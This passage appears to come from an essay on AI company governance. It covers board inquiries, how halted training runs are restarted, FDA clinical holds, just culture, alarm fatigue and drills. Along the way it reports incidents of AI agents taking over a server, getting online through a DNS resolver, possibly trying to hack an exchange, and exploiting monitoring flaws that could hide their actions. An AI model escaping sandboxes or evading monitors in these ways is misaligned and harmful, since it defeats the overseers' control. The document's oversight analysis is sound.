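WilmerHale took about three months to review the events of November 2023. A chief executive cannot remain suspended that long without serious harm to the company, so the board needs a narrower inquiry. Investigators might examine three specific allegations and report within ten days. At OpenAI, one question could have been whether the company's lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the safety board. Investigators could have asked Kwon and read his messages within a day or two.

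An inquiry protects the executive from rumours and means the directors don't have to rely on a single source. But investigators may favour whoever hired them, particularly if they hope for more work. A board could reduce this risk by approving two or three firms before any crisis and picking one by lot when an inquiry is needed. The investigators should report to directors who neither made the allegations nor owe their seats to the executive.

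A deadline can also help an executive who delays handing over documents. If the investigators run out of time because the executive obstructed them, the board should be able to extend the suspension for a few days. The investigators should have to describe the obstruction in writing, so that directors can't use the extension to search for a better case. The published summary should say which allegations the investigators confirmed, rejected or could not settle, without identifying junior witnesses.

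Evidence has to survive long enough for investigators to read it. Sutskever sent his memo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He testified that various lawyers held copies of a second memo, about Brockman. It would be safer to give such documents to an outside lawyer who works only for the board.

### A hearing before the final vote

The executive should see the main allegations and be able to answer them at a hearing before the board votes on dismissal. Two days to prepare might be enough if the executive is already suspended. The hearing could expose a simple mistake in the evidence, such as a screenshot that omits the next message. It would also make the decision easier to defend to employees, who complained in their 2023 letter about the process as well as the result.

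The person who makes the case should not vote on it. Sutskever wrote the memo and then cast one of the four votes. If he had left the room before the vote, five directors would have remained. Under Delaware's default rules, the three outsiders could still have dismissed Altman by three votes to two. They would have had to persuade only each other, but they could not have relied on Sutskever's confidence in his own memo.

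A hearing can also become a formality, because directors who have already drafted the announcement are unlikely to change their minds. They should first hear the executive and the investigators, then meet again the next day to vote. An executive who returns may retaliate against a named witness. The board can sometimes protect the witness by relying on documents instead, but an executive cannot answer an accusation that is too vague. If the only evidence is one anonymous person's word, the board should probably not dismiss anyone.

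### When the executive controls the information

All these steps are harder when the executive controls what the board knows. OpenAI's outside directors could not easily check what Altman told them, so they depended on two senior colleagues who were willing to talk in secret. Other employees may be less willing. The safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 said their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

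A board can't build its own sources of information in the middle of a dispute, so it should already have a budget for its own lawyers and technical advisers, direct access to incident records, and regular private meetings with the heads of security and safety. If the meetings are monthly, the chief executive can't tell from one of them that the directors are considering a suspension. The chief executive should not be able to dismiss the company's top lawyer or head of safety without the board's approval.

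An ambitious head of safety could use private meetings with directors to undermine the chief executive. Directors should therefore ask for documents, check serious claims with someone who has first-hand knowledge, and tell the executive about ordinary complaints. They can keep an allegation secret for a few days while they secure the evidence, but should then put it to the executive or drop it.

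## Restarting, reviewing and handling false alarms

In July 2026, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests soon after repairing the server that agents had taken over, and agents were online again within a day. Repairing the server was not a good enough reason to restart the tests.

Restarting needs its own rule because everyone close to a halt has an incentive that can distort their judgment about when to resume. An officer who stopped a run may want it to stay stopped, since a quick restart can look like an admission that the alarm was false. The team losing money every hour will want to restart before anyone has found the fault. Whoever can approve the restart can ask for something in return. Anthropic, for example, agreed to coordinate with officials on future models while the government was still keeping Fable 5 offline.

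A company can limit this bargaining by tying each condition for restarting to the danger that caused the halt. If a safety committee stops a run because an agent got online, it can reasonably ask the research team to close the gap and prove it is closed. It should not also get a say in the team's next three projects. Giving the committee that say might be good policy, but it can propose this once the run has restarted and the team is free to refuse.

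### The clinical hold

American drug regulators have had a written restart procedure for decades. *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a clinical hold as an FDA order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already under way. A hold is binding, whereas a data monitoring board can only advise a sponsor to stop.

The director of the FDA division reviewing the drug normally decides whether to impose a clinical hold, and can give the order by telephone. According to the FDA's *IND application procedures clinical hold*, officials first try to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. They must explain the hold in writing as soon as possible, and within 30 days.

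During the hold, no new patients may receive the drug. Patients already taking it usually have to stop, but the FDA sometimes lets them continue if the likely benefit outweighs the risk, as NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) explains. A hold can also be partial, so the FDA might forbid a higher dose but let the rest of the trial go on.

To end the hold, the sponsor sends a "complete response" that addresses every problem in the FDA's letter. The agency then has 30 days to reply in writing, a deadline Congress put into law in 1997 (Federal Register, 1998). If the FDA misses the deadline, the trial stays stopped. A sponsor who disagrees with the reasons for the hold can ask for reconsideration. An application that stays on hold for more than a year may become inactive.

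The letter is the most useful part for an AI company to copy. It gives the sponsor a record of what would end the hold, so any demands officials add later are obvious. The 30-day clock is easier to abuse because it starts only when the response is complete, so an official who wanted more time could keep finding something missing.

A more serious weakness is that, under the FDA's (2018) internal procedures, the same division director can impose, continue and lift a hold. A director who imposed a hold by mistake therefore has to admit the error to lift it. An AI company should give the restart decision to someone who neither ordered the halt nor works on the project.

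The FDA's deadlines are also far too long for a training run. At the $1 million an hour in the earlier example, a 30-day pause would cost $720 million. A company could require written reasons within a day and a reply to the team's response within three days.

It would also have to decide what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. The first, provisional pause should still expire by itself. But once a confirming body has found a real danger, restarting by default would reward a team for swamping the reviewer with documents. Passing the overdue request to a second reviewer, and keeping the run stopped until that reviewer decides, would be safer.

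### OpenAI's restart in stages

OpenAI's restart after the Hugging Face attack resembled a series of partial holds, except that the company imposed them on itself. It first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it soon restored a safer, more limited way to run code, then reviewed the paused jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

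OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that smaller-scale training was continuing but the largest planned runs were still on hold. The company wanted to use the smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended.

Many jobs involving Astra, a forthcoming model with potentially critical hacking abilities, had to wait until staff had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety research first. This was sensible, since a pause that stops safety research also stops some of the work needed to end the pause, but it gives researchers a reason to describe whatever they are doing as safety work. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at the company, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal", according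 to Scott, in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*

The new controls failed within five weeks. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training again, to resume only after it had validated its fix and tested the system further.

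OpenAI published these conditions before it restarted, which made them harder to drop quietly. But they did not require it to find out what else its agents had done. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the research firm Transluce had found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. A restart rule should require staff to search for related incidents, because closing one gap does little good if the agents have already found another.

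During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in the company's defences, and one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run code on other people's systems. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its defences and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

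KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during frontier training. BNN Bloomberg does not say whether the restart included the largest run, which had been on hold since the summer.

OpenAI set the conditions for restarting, decided itself whether it had met them, and announced the restart 22 days after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published flaws they had found in the company's internal monitoring earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. The company could make outside verification of such fixes a condition of its next restart.

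### Anthropic's planned delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to make the model behave more reliably as intended. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

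Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei calls this an experiment and has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for AI companies in general.

A planned wait avoids many of the disputes that an emergency pause creates. Nobody has to accuse a team, and a faction can't pick the date to hurt a rival. An engineer who notices something odd on the fifth day of the wait can report it without delaying any research that depends on the model, so a false alarm does little harm. Investors may also object less than executives fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though a newly listed company's price can jump for many reasons.

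However, a planned wait cannot replace the power to stop a run. Anthropic's 14 days begin only after training, but OpenAI's agents got online during training and testing. The wait also ends on a fixed date, whatever the tests have found, unless somebody has the authority to extend it. In the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the wait covers only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, so staff could use the new model for other work from the first day.

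Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

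These objections are mainly about slowing the whole field. Two weeks is more useful for checking a new model, but still tight. In July, OpenAI needed ten days just to find and shut down the last known copy of one model.

### How aviation protects honest mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what an air traffic controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

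The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the contents. They might not have trusted the Federal Aviation Administration with the reports, because it can suspend their licences. The FAA also agrees not to fine or suspend people who break a rule unintentionally and report it within ten days, provided it has not found them in violation in the previous five years. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents are not protected. NASA has received more than two million reports.

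Safety specialists call this approach "just culture". Under a 2014 EU regulation, it means that organisations do not punish staff for actions that fit their training and experience, but do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. In David Marx's 2001 version for hospitals, managers console staff who make a slip, coach those who take a risk without recognising it, and punish those who knowingly ignore a serious risk.

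Such protection can greatly increase reporting. After Denmark introduced confidential, penalty-free reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001, reports rose from 15 in a year to 980, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international aviation safety group. The same law also made reporting compulsory, which must account for some of the rise.

An AI company could treat mistaken alarms in the same way. An officer who misreads a confusing log needs a clearer log, and one who skips a required check needs training. Someone who edits a log to get a rival's run stopped should lose their job. Investigators can establish these facts without guessing at a motive. Unlike pilots, who mostly report their own mistakes, an engineer who stops a run is often criticising a colleague's work, and the colleague may retaliate even if the company doesn't.

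### Why penalties deter the wrong people

Suppose a company fines staff whose alarms prove false, and an engineer sees an alert with a 4.5% chance of being real, as in the earlier example. If the engineer reports every such alert, about 21 reports will bring a fine for each one that proves correct. Reporting therefore loses the engineer money on average unless the reward for a correct report is more than 21 times the fine.

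A rival who wants to delay the project gains from raising a groundless alarm whenever the delay is worth more to them than the fine for a false alarm. A small fine could therefore silence most honest engineers without deterring a determined faction, and a fine large enough to deter the faction would make honest reporting even rarer. Reducing what a faction can gain and punishing only proven dishonesty is more effective.

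Outsiders can find it hard to tell discipline from retaliation. OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired in 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had broken its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. Balesni believed that all three were fired for putting safety before the company's interests.

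A company could reassure other employees by requiring an independent reviewer to approve the dismissal of anyone who had raised a safety concern in the past year. Some employees who expected to be fired might then raise a concern to protect themselves, so the reviewer should check whether the case against them began before they raised it.

### Making factional alarms less rewarding

One safeguard is to publish the reasons for each halt internally within a few days. A dishonest first actor can write a convincing explanation, but others can check its specific claims against the logs, and the story will be hard to change later. Details that might help an attacker or expose a witness may need to be left out and shared only with a few reviewers.

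The company should also log every use of the power, along with requests that an officer refused and threats to call a halt. Otherwise, a head of safety who wins concessions by threatening pauses would appear never to have used the power. Someone outside the teams involved should keep the log.

Reviewers can then look for patterns by person and target, but these are easy to misread. Suppose one team carries out 30% of a company's runs, and an engineer's last five alarms were all about that team. If alarms were spread evenly across runs, the chance of this would be only 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But if 400 engineers had each raised five alarms, about one of them would probably match the pattern by luck. The engineer might also sit next to the team, or the team might be careless. Reviewers therefore have good reason to examine the five alarms individually, but the pattern alone doesn't justify punishing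 anyone.

The strongest safeguard is to prevent the first actor from benefiting from the outcome. Besides leaving the halted run's computers idle for a day, the company could bar the first actor's team from taking over the halted team's staff, budget or projects for perhaps six months. If a real emergency shows that the safety team needs more people, someone else can propose hiring them. The rule cannot remove every benefit, since a rival may be satisfied if the other team misses its launch date.

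### Whether false alarms make people stop responding

Even honest false alarms do harm if they teach people to ignore later alarms. In an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), people worked on a task while alarms sounded that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants responded at a rate that roughly matched the share of true alarms. If duty officers did the same when 4.5% of alerts were real, they would respond to about 4 of the 95 real emergencies that the detector caught.

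Bonafide and colleagues (2015) found a similar effect when they filmed nurses at a children's hospital, where 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these needless alarms a nurse had heard in the past two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm. Busy periods might explain part of the delay.

The evidence from tornado warnings is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings were false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the American south-east and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents said they would take shelter. Most respondents thought the warnings were more accurate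 than they were.

Duty officers are more like the nurses than the residents, because they hear many alarms in one shift. A company should not rely on them to take each alert as seriously as the first. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity unless they can rule out a real problem helps with this, and an automatic second test could reduce how many alerts reach a person. Directors may hear only two alarms a year, so they are less likely to become numb to them, but they may remember who was wrong last time.

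### Reviewing a halt afterwards

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s. Soldiers compare what they meant to do with what happened, then discuss why and what to change. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and found that such debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average.

An AI company should review false alarms, and alerts that staff decided to ignore, as carefully as real emergencies. Reviewers need a record of what the officer could see at the time, because a halt that looks foolish afterwards may have been right given that information. Reviewers should not decide on discipline. International aviation rules similarly require accident investigators to aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, partly because people who fear punishment hide what they know.

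Organisations often write down lessons and then fail to apply them. In *Lessons We Don't Learn* (2006), Donahue and Tuohy found that American emergency services reported the same failures in disaster after disaster, including poor communication and confusion over who was in charge. Each recommendation therefore needs a deadline and a named person responsible for carrying it out. The restart reviewer could refuse to approve the run until the most urgent changes were in place.

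### Rehearsing the stop and the restart

On 13 January 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency was holding a drill, but the recorded message included the words "this is not a drill", and the officer later said he had believed the attack was real. Supervisors realised the mistake within minutes, but the agency had no prepared message for cancelling an alert, and people waited 38 minutes for the correction. The agency fired the officer, began requiring two people to send an alert, and prepared a cancellation message.

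The agency had practised sending alerts but had not prepared properly to withdraw one. An AI company could make the same mistake if its drills end once the run is stopped. Staff should also practise collecting the evidence, writing the reasons, getting a decision from the confirming body and restarting safely. In some drills, the alarm should turn out to be false, so that they get used to admitting a false alarm quickly.

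Exercises often reveal dull administrative problems that nobody would think to look for. Google has run large annual exercises since 2006, in which staff respond to simulated disasters and sometimes switch off real systems. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes an early exercise in which employees needed to buy diesel for a data centre's generators and did not know how to get emergency spending approved. At an AI company, an exercise might reveal that an officer who is allowed to stop a run has a password that doesn't work on that cluster.

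But a problem can remain unfixed after it is found. In July 2004, officials rehearsed their response to a fictional hurricane that flooded New Orleans. Follow-up work fell behind schedule, partly for lack of money, and plans were still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

Other industries decide how often to hold drills based on how quickly people forget and how much an exercise costs. Ships' crews usually practise fighting fires and abandoning ship every month. Large American airports discuss their emergency plans every year and hold a full-scale exercise at least every three years, while nuclear power plants hold a full exercise with the local authorities every two years. People who learn resuscitation lose much of the skill within months, so an annual drill is probably too infrequent for a duty officer.

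An AI company could test its automatic stop every week on a small, disposable run, and again after any change to the software. OpenAI's automatic stop failed on 20 September, and frequent tests on realistic runs might have exposed the fault beforehand. Each duty officer could practise a full halt every three months, including some unannounced ones at night. Directors could rehearse twice a year with the confirming body and the outside lawyers. At least one of those exercises should involve an executive who refuses to accept the halt, and somebody other than the chief executive should choose the scenario.
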